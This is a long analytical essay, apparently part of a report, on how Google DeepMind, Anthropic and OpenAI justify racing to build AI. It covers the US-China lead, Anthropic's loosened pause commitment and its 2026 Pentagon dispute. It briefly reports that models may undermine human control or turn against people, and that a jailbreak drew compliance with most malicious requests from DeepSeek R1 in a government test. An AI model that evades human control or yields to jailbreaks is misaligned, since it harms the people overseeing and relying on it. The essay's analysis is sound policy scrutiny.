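Hassabis was still warning about "race conditions", the pressure to outpace rival companies or countries, when Axios published *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* in March 2026. Axios observed that when one company refuses something on safety grounds, another is likely to step in, as OpenAI had done within hours of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Google, where Hassabis ran the AI lab, provided another example with its agreement the following month.

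In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a standards body, led by the United States and overseen by the federal government, that would have to assess frontier models before companies could deploy them in the country, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. This was much stricter than the voluntary tests Google had proposed in March 2025, and he allowed for a coordinated slowdown if the risks became serious enough. The plan was also less international than what he had called for in Paris. ITPro doubted that foreign companies would submit to American approval, since the only incentive was access to the American market. A Chinese lab with enough customers elsewhere could ignore the body.

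It is hard to know how far Hassabis was speaking for Google. In August he gave up running Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, so that he could "focus on the big picture". Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described the company as struggling to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and quoted a memo about the changes in which Pichai wrote that "we have to accelerate all this work".

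### A limit on uses

In the revised principles, Google promises to advance the frontier through "rapid iteration" because AI can bring economic growth and scientific discoveries, but it gives no reason for reaching advanced AI before anyone else. Hassabis and Manyika argue that democracies should lead only in the accompanying post, where they say the purpose of that lead is to protect people, promote growth and support national security. They do not suggest using any of it for safety research.

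Safety remains one of Google's goals. On the day of the revision, the company also updated its Frontier Safety Framework, its procedures for severe risks, to address models that deliberately undermine human control. But under the revised principles, Google weighs safety against benefits and no longer rules out any use on safety grounds. The principles contain no specific requests to government, which Google made later in its March submission.

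Neither the 2018 principles nor the 2025 revision includes a condition under which Google would slow down AI development. The 2018 list of applications Google would not pursue did not limit the speed of development, since a lab can refuse every weapons contract and still train larger models as fast as it can. Dropping the list therefore did nothing to help democracies "lead in AI development", though it gave their armed forces more ways to use what Google had already developed.

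The revision is hard to describe as a change in the safety-first case. Google withdrew a commitment it had made after a dispute about military work and human rights, and it had never presented that commitment as a way to keep safety research ahead of capabilities. DeepMind's 2014 condition, which Turner considers a broken promise, is closer to the safety-first case because Hassabis sought safety guarantees when he sold the lab.

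## Anthropic's 2026 papers on keeping ahead of China

In a conversation in early 2025, Amodei argued that a lead over China could give American labs time for safety work, but Anthropic left this argument out of its submissions to the government that year. The argument returned in two public texts in 2026. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) described the dangers of powerful AI in some 20,000 words and explained why he thought nobody could avoid them by stopping development. Four months later, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) set out how the United States could stay ahead of China and why a larger lead would make AI safer.

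### Why Amodei rules out stopping

In his essay of 26 January, Amodei describes five kinds of danger: AI systems that turn against people, individuals who use AI for mass destruction, governments and companies that use it to seize power, economic upheaval, and unforeseeable side effects. He asks only near the end whether developers could avoid these dangers by stopping, and he calls the idea "fundamentally untenable".

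He argues that the formula for powerful AI is little more than data and computing power, so if one company declines to build it, others will do so almost as quickly. If every company in the democratic world stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He cannot see how anyone would persuade them to stop, because AI has so much economic and military value to them, and especially because he thinks there is no meaningful way to enforce a deal.

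He considers at most "a slight moderation" possible. Democracies would delay autocracies' progress toward powerful AI by a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking machines. Democracies could use that time to build AI more carefully, while still moving fast enough "to comfortably beat the autocracies". Laws and industry standards would restrain competition among companies in the democracies.

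Amodei makes the extended case in his essay, where he says the lead would give democracies time to work on safety and still win "comfortably". How much time depends on what "comfortably" means. Suppose export controls lengthen the American lead from 6 months to 24. Democracies could then spend 12 months on safety if a comfortable win means finishing 12 months ahead, but only four if it means finishing 20 months ahead. Amodei gives no figure, so a government could not tell from the essay when to start using the extra time or when to stop.

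Amodei's case against an international agreement is weaker than his case for export controls. He expects the controls to work because advanced chips are scarce and very hard to make. But that scarcity could also help enforce a limit on training, because inspectors could count chips and watch large data centres. Such an agreement would need China's consent and inspections on both sides, and Amodei may be right that neither country would accept them. He still does not explain why chips can support export controls but not a limit on training. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a long critical review, agrees with him about export controls but objects that he does not even discuss building the capacity to slow down later. Amodei's one exception to his scepticism about international cooperation is biological weapons. He sees some chance of a global agreement on them because dictatorships do not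 want bioterrorism either.

### Whom Amodei fears

Amodei ranks the groups that might use AI to seize power by their access to AI, their existing political power and their record of repression. He puts China's government first because only the United States is ahead of it in AI, it rules autocratically and it already uses AI for surveillance, including of the Uyghurs. He calls it an "existential imperative" to prevent China's government from taking the lead in AI. Democracies with advanced AI come second, followed by non-democratic countries that host large data centres, and then AI companies, including his own. The ranking covers only people who might abuse AI, and Amodei does not claim that China's government is a greater danger than AI that escapes human control.

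He does not think a balance of power would be enough protection. Recursive self-improvement may make a country that gets ahead impossible to catch. Even if several powers stayed level, each could use AI to repress its own population. He doesn't trust nuclear deterrence either, because powerful AI might find hidden submarines or disable the satellites that detect a launch. He therefore wants democracies to use AI for defence and intelligence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

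Amodei applies this rule to four uses of AI. He considers mass surveillance of a country's own citizens and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. He would allow fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy under close oversight, because he thinks both have legitimate uses in defending a democracy. He mainly fears that a handful of people could command a drone army without needing anyone else to obey.

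Amodei also thinks existing law doesn't fully protect Americans from AI surveillance. The US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution. People could never listen to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out most citizens' loyalties. Amodei would support new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment, to prevent this. He also wants an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, some of which he would treat as crimes against humanity.

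OpenAI also said, in its definition of democratic AI, that governments should not use AI to amass power, but Amodei went further by naming practices that the United States should forbid itself. His plan is weak on timing, because Anthropic was already supplying AI to American defence and intelligence agencies before the laws he wanted existed. Until Congress passes them, the limits depend largely on what companies can get into their contracts. The week the essay came out, Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* noted reports that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

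Other critics rejected the ranking itself. *On the Adolescence of Technology* names the United States as the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, also published in Current Affairs, argues that dividing the world into democracies and autocracies produces an arms race, and points out that Amodei never mentions the United Nations. Amodei concedes that safeguards are eroding in some democracies. But his argument requires only that a democratic government with powerful AI be less dangerous than an autocratic one, and neither critic refutes that.

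### Chips and nuclear weapons

Six days before the essay appeared, Amodei attacked President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to Chinese customers. The US government would receive 25% of the revenue, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei called the sales "crazy" and compared them to supplying North Korea with nuclear weapons, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Semafor noted that Nvidia, whose interests he was speaking against, was a major investor in Anthropic.

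In the essay he extended the comparison, likening people who defend the sales as a way to spread American technology to someone who boasts that Boeing made the casings for North Korea's missiles. According to Transformer, China had allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s by the end of January.

Comparing the chips to nuclear warheads is effective but misleading. Chinese companies would use most of the chips for ordinary commercial work, and some for the medical and scientific research that Amodei had said in 2025 everyone should share, while a warhead has only one use. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that he recommends his company's chips to his family but does not recommend atomic bombs to anybody. Amodei has a better argument, which he had already made in 2025 and which doesn't need the comparison. He says that chips sold now would help China in the few years when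 he expects powerful AI to arrive.

### Two futures for 2028

Anthropic published its paper on China on 14 May. In April it had given selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software flaws on its own. Using the model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic took this as a sign that AI progress was accelerating and warned that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, China's government would have had first access to it.

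The company divides the competition into four fronts:

- **Intelligence:** which countries develop the most capable models.
- **Domestic adoption:** which countries put AI to use most effectively in business and government.
- **Global distribution:** which countries supply the chips and models on which the world economy runs.
- **Resilience:** which countries stay politically stable while AI changes their economies.

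Anthropic considers model intelligence the most important factor, but thinks a country with slightly weaker models could still take the lead by putting them to use faster and selling them more cheaply. Anthropic uses the word "race" itself but warns that it can wrongly suggest a finish line, because the company expects the contest to continue.

It then describes two possible worlds in 2028. In one, the United States has tightened export controls and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. Most of the world uses American AI, democracies write the rules, and Washington has more leverage over Beijing. In the other, the United States has left loopholes in its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China's army and companies adopt them quickly. Chinese hackers have penetrated more foreign infrastructure, and Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres across much of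 the developing world.

In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticised Anthropic's choice of only two scenarios. At least two others matter for safety. The United States could have a long lead but pass no safety rules, or the two countries could be evenly matched and agree on safety rules. Anthropic's first scenario combines a long lead with good rules, but export controls produce at most the lead.

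### How Anthropic gets to a longer lead

Anthropic's case for a 12 to 24 month lead relies on compute. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, which found that Huawei would produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that, under tighter controls, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

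The first figure compares the planned output of one company in each country. It leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, chips China already has or obtains abroad, and the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. The second estimates how much compute each country could use, which matters more for training models, but it assumes that the policy Anthropic recommends is adopted.

If compute is so decisive, the American lead in models should already be long, yet Anthropic put it at "at least several months". Its explanation is that Chinese labs get around the controls in three ways:

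- **Smuggling.** US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but hardly $10 billion. If the charges are true, this one case was already well above his lower figure.
- **Renting chips abroad.** The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in data centres in Southeast Asia. American export law does not reach this practice, because it covers the sale of chips and not their use from a distance.
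- **Distillation.** Chinese labs open thousands of fraudulent accounts with American companies and train their own models on the answers they collect. A former ByteDance researcher called it a shortcut that saves labs from building their own supply of training data.

This is good evidence that the workarounds exist, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how many months each one accounts for, so its figure of 12 to 24 months is a target rather than a forecast. Chinese researchers also find better algorithms. Anthropic replies that finding them takes many experiments, and so a lot of compute. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how much of China's progress came from its own research.

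Anthropic wants the US government to impose stricter controls on smuggling, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment, and to provide more money for enforcement. It wants Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and asks the government to help American labs detect them and share information. It also wants the government to promote exports of American AI, so that Chinese suppliers cannot establish themselves in other countries.

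The request for exports conflicts with the request for stricter controls. A Chinese lab might rent any American chip in a foreign data centre, so Washington would have to restrict remote access before it encouraged more sales. More exports could also put large data centres in non-democratic countries, which came third on Amodei's list of threats.

Anthropic's case for urgency depends on how quickly a better model changes the balance of power. The company thinks an army could field a new capability "in weeks, not years". Ding answers that general-purpose technologies spread slowly, and that electricity took decades to transform armed forces. If AI takes ten years or more, the controls bring less benefit, and their main drawback, that they encourage China to build its own chip industry, matters more. The Firefox case suggests that Anthropic is right about hacking, where a small team can use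 a new model almost at once. Ding has the better historical evidence on how whole armies reorganise, though one of his readers objected that he did not take seriously how fast AI might improve.

### Does a close race make AI less safe?

Anthropic argues that if Chinese models are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries will feel more pressure to release products without careful testing. It adds that governments may hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Amodei had raised this worry about American legislation with Schneider in 2025. Anthropic also expects talks with Chinese experts on AI safety to go best while the United States has a large advantage, because the country will then have more influence.

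Anthropic's evidence concerns the precautions that Chinese labs take. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. When CAISI, the US government's testing body, used a common jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Anthropic also cites an independent assessment from April 2026, which found that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was far less likely than American frontier models to refuse requests related to CBRN weapons.

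The count of 13 labs is based on what they published, so it doesn't show how many ran tests without publishing the results. The 94% figure comes from one technique and a model that was about a year old when Anthropic cited it. That test and the one on Kimi measure resistance to misuse, not whether people can keep control of a model. Still, the gap between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss, and the Kimi result suggests that the problem has continued.

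More seriously, this evidence shows that Chinese labs take fewer precautions than American ones, but it does not support the claim that a close race weakens precautions. For that, Anthropic would need cases in which labs cut their testing because a rival had caught up, and it gives none. American labs also compete with one another, so two labs a month apart would still have a reason to hurry even if both were two years ahead of China. Amodei addressed this in January by proposing a common legal framework for companies in democracies, but Anthropic did not ask for one in May.

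The same evidence supports a different argument for a lead. Chinese labs often release models that anyone can download, and users can then remove any safeguards. If a downloadable equivalent of Mythos appeared 24 months after the original instead of six, software companies would have 18 more months to fix their products, as Firefox's developers did, before criminals could download the same tool. This is differential technological development in Bostrom's original sense, because the defence arrives before the danger. The argument doesn't depend on assumptions about how labs behave under pressure.

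Anthropic's claim about dialogue is harder to judge. A country with a large lead can offer and threaten more, but the country that is behind has good reason to suspect that any safety rule would make its disadvantage permanent. Ding argues that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, particularly if countries come to rely on checks built into the chips to verify an agreement. He allows that the controls may be worthwhile despite this drawback, but thinks Anthropic should have acknowledged it.

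### The five questions

| Question | Amodei, January 2026 | Anthropic, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Why build fast or first? | Others would continue if democracies stopped, and an autocracy with the best AI might be impossible to resist | The leading country will shape the rules for AI, and China's government would use a lead for repression and military power |
| Is safety a goal, a limit or a means? | A goal, in tension with staying ahead | A goal, and one of several reasons for wanting a lead |
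| What is the lead for? | Building powerful AI more carefully, and defending democracies | Setting rules, national security, economic growth and influence over safety in China |
| When would the lab slow down? | Slightly, once chip controls have created a buffer | No condition |
| What should government do? | Stop chip sales to China, require transparency from labs, limit its own use of AI | Tighten chip controls, act against distillation, promote exports |

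Both texts extend the safety-first case, but the second does so less clearly. In January, Amodei wanted to use part of the lead to proceed more cautiously. In Anthropic's preferred version of 2028, the lead is still growing, so no one is using it that way. The paper says democracies would have "breathing room" to set rules, but it proposes none for American labs.

### Do the remedies match the dangers?

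Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay's remedies were more worth reading than its warnings. Shakeel Hashim took the opposite view in Transformer. Amodei thinks powerful AI may be one or two years away, but to address the risk of losing control of it, he proposes starting with laws that make labs disclose their safety practices and adding binding rules when the evidence justifies them. Hashim pointed out that almost three years passed between the release of ChatGPT and California's SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, and saw no reason to expect legislators to pass something stricter in less than one year. He also noted that Amodei warns about non-democratic countries with large data centres while letting such countries invest in Anthropic.

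Amodei anticipates part of this criticism. He thinks that regulation imposes costs on people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right, and that extreme demands provoke a backlash. He sees "a decent chance" that much stronger action will become necessary, but first wants more evidence of concrete danger, partly so that legislators know what to regulate.

His answer explains why he would start with limited rules, but even if disclosure brings the evidence sooner, legislators will still need time to act on it. They could reduce this delay by passing a law now whose stricter requirements apply automatically once a model reaches a certain level of danger. Amodei asked the Senate for something close to this in 2023, when he proposed checkpoints during training. In a later essay, he conceded much of Hashim's point when he worried that early policy measures were "at least a year out of step"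 with AI's progress.

### Safety and American advantage

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* accepts that frontier AI could be catastrophically misused and that democracies need a strategy to protect it. But it objects that Anthropic often merges the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety governance with the claim that the United States should keep a decisive advantage over China. The more convincingly a lab describes AI as a potential catastrophe, the stronger the American case for restricting China becomes. Beijing then has more reason to see American labs as part of a national security project and their safety standards as a way to exclude China. The article warns that both governments could respond by taking closer control of their labs. It prefers a suggestion by OpenAI's Chris Lehane that America use its lead to build a global oversight system that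 might include China.

Amodei's essay gives a reasonable answer. It keeps the two claims separate, saying that careful development is "in genuine tension" with staying ahead, and proposes chip controls to ease that tension. Anthropic's answer in May is weaker. The company wrote that it respects the Chinese people, supports dialogue on safety and would worry about any powerful authoritarian government with frontier AI. Chinese officials are likely to pay more attention to the three requests, which all either restrict Chinese companies or help American ones compete with them. A rule that also bound American labs, such as the transparency laws Amodei supported in January, would give Chinese officials some evidence that safety means more than keeping China behind.

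## Two decisions of February 2026: a looser pause commitment and a refusal to the Pentagon

In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic made two decisions that tested its stated reasons for building AI. On February 24, it withdrew a promise to stop training models that it could not make safe enough. On February 26, Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without two limits, even though officials had threatened to punish the company.

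The two decisions were probably unrelated, despite being made in the same month. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of the policy at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for a looser pause commitment since February 2025. That was five months before the company signed its Pentagon contract.

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Karnofsky had worked out the basic idea that year with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The idea was that a company would state in advance which safeguards it needed before it trained a model with a given dangerous ability. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If it could not meet the next level's safeguards in time, it would pause development and deployment, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s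 RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI.

This rule put differential technological development into practice, because capability work had to wait whenever safety work fell behind. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the rule "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

The promise always had an exception. In the first version, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. In October 2024 it widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case it would also press the US government to regulate.

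### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Regardless of what rivals do, Anthropic will keep its existing protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons and publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It will also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments". The more demanding safeguards are in the industry-wide list, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

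An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still delay. The conditions apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined in February as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
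| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close behind, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | Nothing specific |

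The last row is not in Anthropic's appendix, but it follows from the other three. Suppose four labs are about to build highly capable models, and three can show their models are safe. Because the fourth cannot, Anthropic has no duty to delay, even if its own safeguards are worse than those of the other three. Anthropic also admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Karnofsky thought these promises, as written, had "pretty low" benefits and drawbacks.

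In April Anthropic softened the appendix, adding that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. The July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps that sentence. The company does sometimes hold a model back. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that at the end of November it announced a six-week delay to its latest model to strengthen safeguards. But a promise to consider a pause still lets the company decide whether to pause, and the company also decides which models count as dangerous. In July Anthropic revised its closely related threshold for automated research and conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

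### Rival companies, not China

Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. The danger from AI depends on what all developers do, so one developer that paused alone might make the world less safe. Developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the one that paused would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

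Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Futurism. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

These reasons are about rival companies, with no mention of China. Karnofsky wrote that some companies close behind the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, but he declined to say which. They might include Chinese or American labs. A month earlier, Amodei had made a different argument, that authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democratic world stopped.

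Anthropic's promise to delay while ahead makes a rule of Amodei's argument that a lead gives labs time for safety work, which none of the company's earlier texts on China had done. But the promise applies only when Anthropic has a significant lead over all its competitors, so a longer American lead over China would not trigger it by itself. Suppose export controls have put every Chinese lab two years behind, but OpenAI is one month behind Anthropic. By Amodei's argument, American labs have time for safety work, but under the policy Anthropic has no significant lead and therefore no duty to delay.

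The new policy also weakened a protection that the national-security case depends on. People generally understood the old policy to require Anthropic to protect its most advanced models from theft by state-backed hackers. Williams and Freund note that this level of security is now only a recommendation for the industry. If Chinese spies copied a frontier model, the United States could quickly lose its lead, a danger Anthropic itself had stressed to the White House in 2025. Karnofsky answers that he saw no way to reach that level of security within about two years without pausing development or slowing the company almost as much. Anthropic still plans ambitious research on the problem, but it no longer has to wait for the results before moving ahead with new models.

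### A broken promise or a design flaw

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* at the online forum LessWrong, one critic recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was an explicit, binding commitment, unlike any vague promise not to advance capabilities. Another critic wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise to pause.

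Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, which had always included exceptions, but he accepted that the company was responsible for giving a different impression. The written record partly supports both sides. The exceptions existed, but the first was for an extreme emergency, and Anthropic was still advertising a "public commitment" nine months before withdrawing it. By the definitions used here, Anthropic abandoned the commitment.

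Karnofsky's case for loosening the pause commitment does not rest only on competition. He also argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's assessment of its own models. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have had to pause, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgments, but he had felt the pressure.

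This testimony is persuasive because it is unflattering to the company. But it also shows that the promise was restraining Anthropic, or would have soon. Another way to remove the pressure would have been to let outsiders decide when a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic only partly moved toward this. It said it would work toward regular outside review, but in February it required review only when the public version of a report on a highly capable model left out important information.

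Karnofsky's other argument is about a "grey zone" in the evidence, where a company can't show that its models are safe or convince others that they are dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping novices make biological or chemical weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects a long grey zone for worse dangers too. He thinks a company that paused during this period would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

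The old promise was meant partly to persuade others, and he may well be right about how they would react. But it was also meant to keep Anthropic's own models from doing harm, and for that purpose the company's own doubts were reason enough to pause. The burden of proof it accepted in March 2023 would have required it to hold back a model in the grey zone. The new policy lets Anthropic go ahead with such a model if a competitor is close, as long as it explains why. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of its directors, must approve.

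Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without the old policy, because that took coordinated work by many teams with other priorities. He attributes the improvement mostly to a public goal that leaders supported, and much less to the threat of a pause. He therefore expects ambitious but achievable goals to work better than unreachable ones.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They would rather the company be honest about that than make a promise it would not keep. They still worried that 11 other companies, which had adopted similar frameworks, might copy Anthropic and weaken theirs without adding anything in return.

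Safety is still a goal in the new policy, and the new reports may help outsiders see how far Anthropic is from reaching it. But whether safety concerns slow Anthropic's development now depends largely on what competitors do.

### OpenAI's clause and its mission statement

OpenAI had made a similar exception ten months earlier. In the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, it wrote that it might adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it would check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall danger. Like Anthropic, it named no country, so an American rival could trigger the clause as easily as a Chinese one.

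OpenAI's exception is narrower in one respect. It applies only after a competitor releases a dangerous system, while Anthropic's promise to delay can lapse once a competitor comes close to building one.

OpenAI also changed how it described its mission in its tax filings. It had written that it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", unconstrained by a need to generate financial return. In its filing for 2024, it wrote only that it would ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The removal of "safely" is weak evidence of a change of mind, though it attracted attention, because the Charter had stated the mission without the word since 2018. The exception in the Preparedness Framework matters more because it covers what OpenAI may do when a rival is less careful.

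### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how its customers could use models it had already built. The company had held a Pentagon contract since July 2025. By Amodei's account, it was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks, where staff used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The contracts had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

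The Pentagon now wanted access for all lawful purposes and said it would work only with companies that agreed. According to Scientific American, a senior official had already told Axios that Anthropic would "pay a price" for forcing the Pentagon's hand. TechRadar's *We cannot in good conscience accede to their request* reported that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company until Friday 27 February to provide full access.

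Officials threatened to remove Claude from the department's systems and to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which Amodei described as a label reserved for America's adversaries. They also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make the company drop its limits.

The Pentagon reasonably argued that legislators and courts decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier that can forbid a lawful use has power nobody elected it to hold. Amodei accepted much of this. He agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Anthropic later said that its limits covered broad areas of use and that it did not want to take part in operational decisions.

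### A refusal on national-security grounds

Amodei (2026) began *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* by affirming the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries. To show good faith, he wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and that it had campaigned for chip controls.

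He then used the same argument to justify the limits. If AI is worth building first to protect democracy, a democracy should not use it in ways that undermine democracy at home. In January he had set out a rule against uses that would make democracies more like their autocratic opponents, and the refusal applied that rule to a paying customer.

His reasons for the two limits were different. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, and argued that where it was legal, the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little on its own, but a powerful model could combine them into a picture of any person's life, and do so for the whole population. This is a good answer to the Pentagon's demand to allow all lawful uses, since such surveillance may be lawful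 only because legislators did not foresee it.

The objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei wrote that such weapons might be critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He had offered to help the Pentagon make these weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. This limit could therefore disappear as the technology and its oversight improve, while the limit on surveillance would presumably remain.

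The limit on surveillance protects only people in the United States. Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work but did not say how much surveillance of foreigners a democracy should allow. A domestic limit fits an argument about protecting American democracy from its own government, but it is less reassuring to people in the allied countries that Amodei wants in his coalition.

He also called two of the threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. They are only partly contradictory. A department can fear a supplier because it depends on the product and the supplier may restrict its use. But the two remedies conflict, because one would drive Claude out of military systems and the other would force Anthropic to keep supplying it.

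### The designation and the lawsuits

The government carried out two of its threats. President Trump announced that all federal systems would drop Anthropic, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Amodei later apologised for an internal post that was written within hours of these announcements and leaked to the press.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations. In August a federal judge in Northern California found that one of them was "unlawful retaliation" and that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

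A month later, on 25 September, the government won the other case when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see a security risk in the continued integration of Claude into its systems. The decision supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and said it was considering further review.

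The two rulings can both stand because they concern different legal powers. They determine when the government may exclude a supplier, not whether Claude should help with surveillance or autonomous weapons.

### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of the Pentagon's move against Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply models for classified networks and said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns. Critics said the agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of American citizens, according to Axios. If they are right, the agreement is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of democratic AI, in which governments do not use the technology to control their citizens. Google followed with its own classified agreement in April.

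The refusal therefore did not keep frontier AI away from the uses Amodei objected to. He probably had not expected it to, since he offered in his statement to help the Pentagon switch smoothly to another provider. Anthropic lost a large customer, and possibly some business with defence contractors. It also gained from the publicity, with Claude's app rising to the top of Apple's download charts within days. That gain makes the refusal somewhat weaker evidence of sacrifice, but Amodei could not have counted on the publicity when he wrote his statement, and the threats against the company were serious.

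### Acting alone

Anthropic reasoned about competitors in opposite ways that week. On Tuesday it loosened its pause commitment, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little because other developers would carry on. On Thursday it refused the Pentagon even though another developer could take its place, and one promptly did. If it had followed Tuesday's reasoning, it might have accepted the contract to keep some influence over how the military used AI.

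Distinguishing responsibility for a particular use from responsibility for the total risk partly reconciles the two decisions. Amodei wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's request, an objection a person can have whatever others do. In its scaling policy, Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry, where the effect of one company's restraint depends on the other companies. The distinction does not fully reconcile the decisions, because if an Anthropic model helped someone make a biological weapon, the company would be just as responsible for that as for surveillance carried out with Claude.

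What Anthropic stood to lose from each kind of restraint probably explains more. Anthropic believes it must be at the frontier to do useful safety research, and it could stay there after refusing one customer but not after a long pause. So it kept firm safety limits on what customers could do with Claude, even under heavy government pressure, but was not willing to accept an equally firm limit on the pace of its own development.

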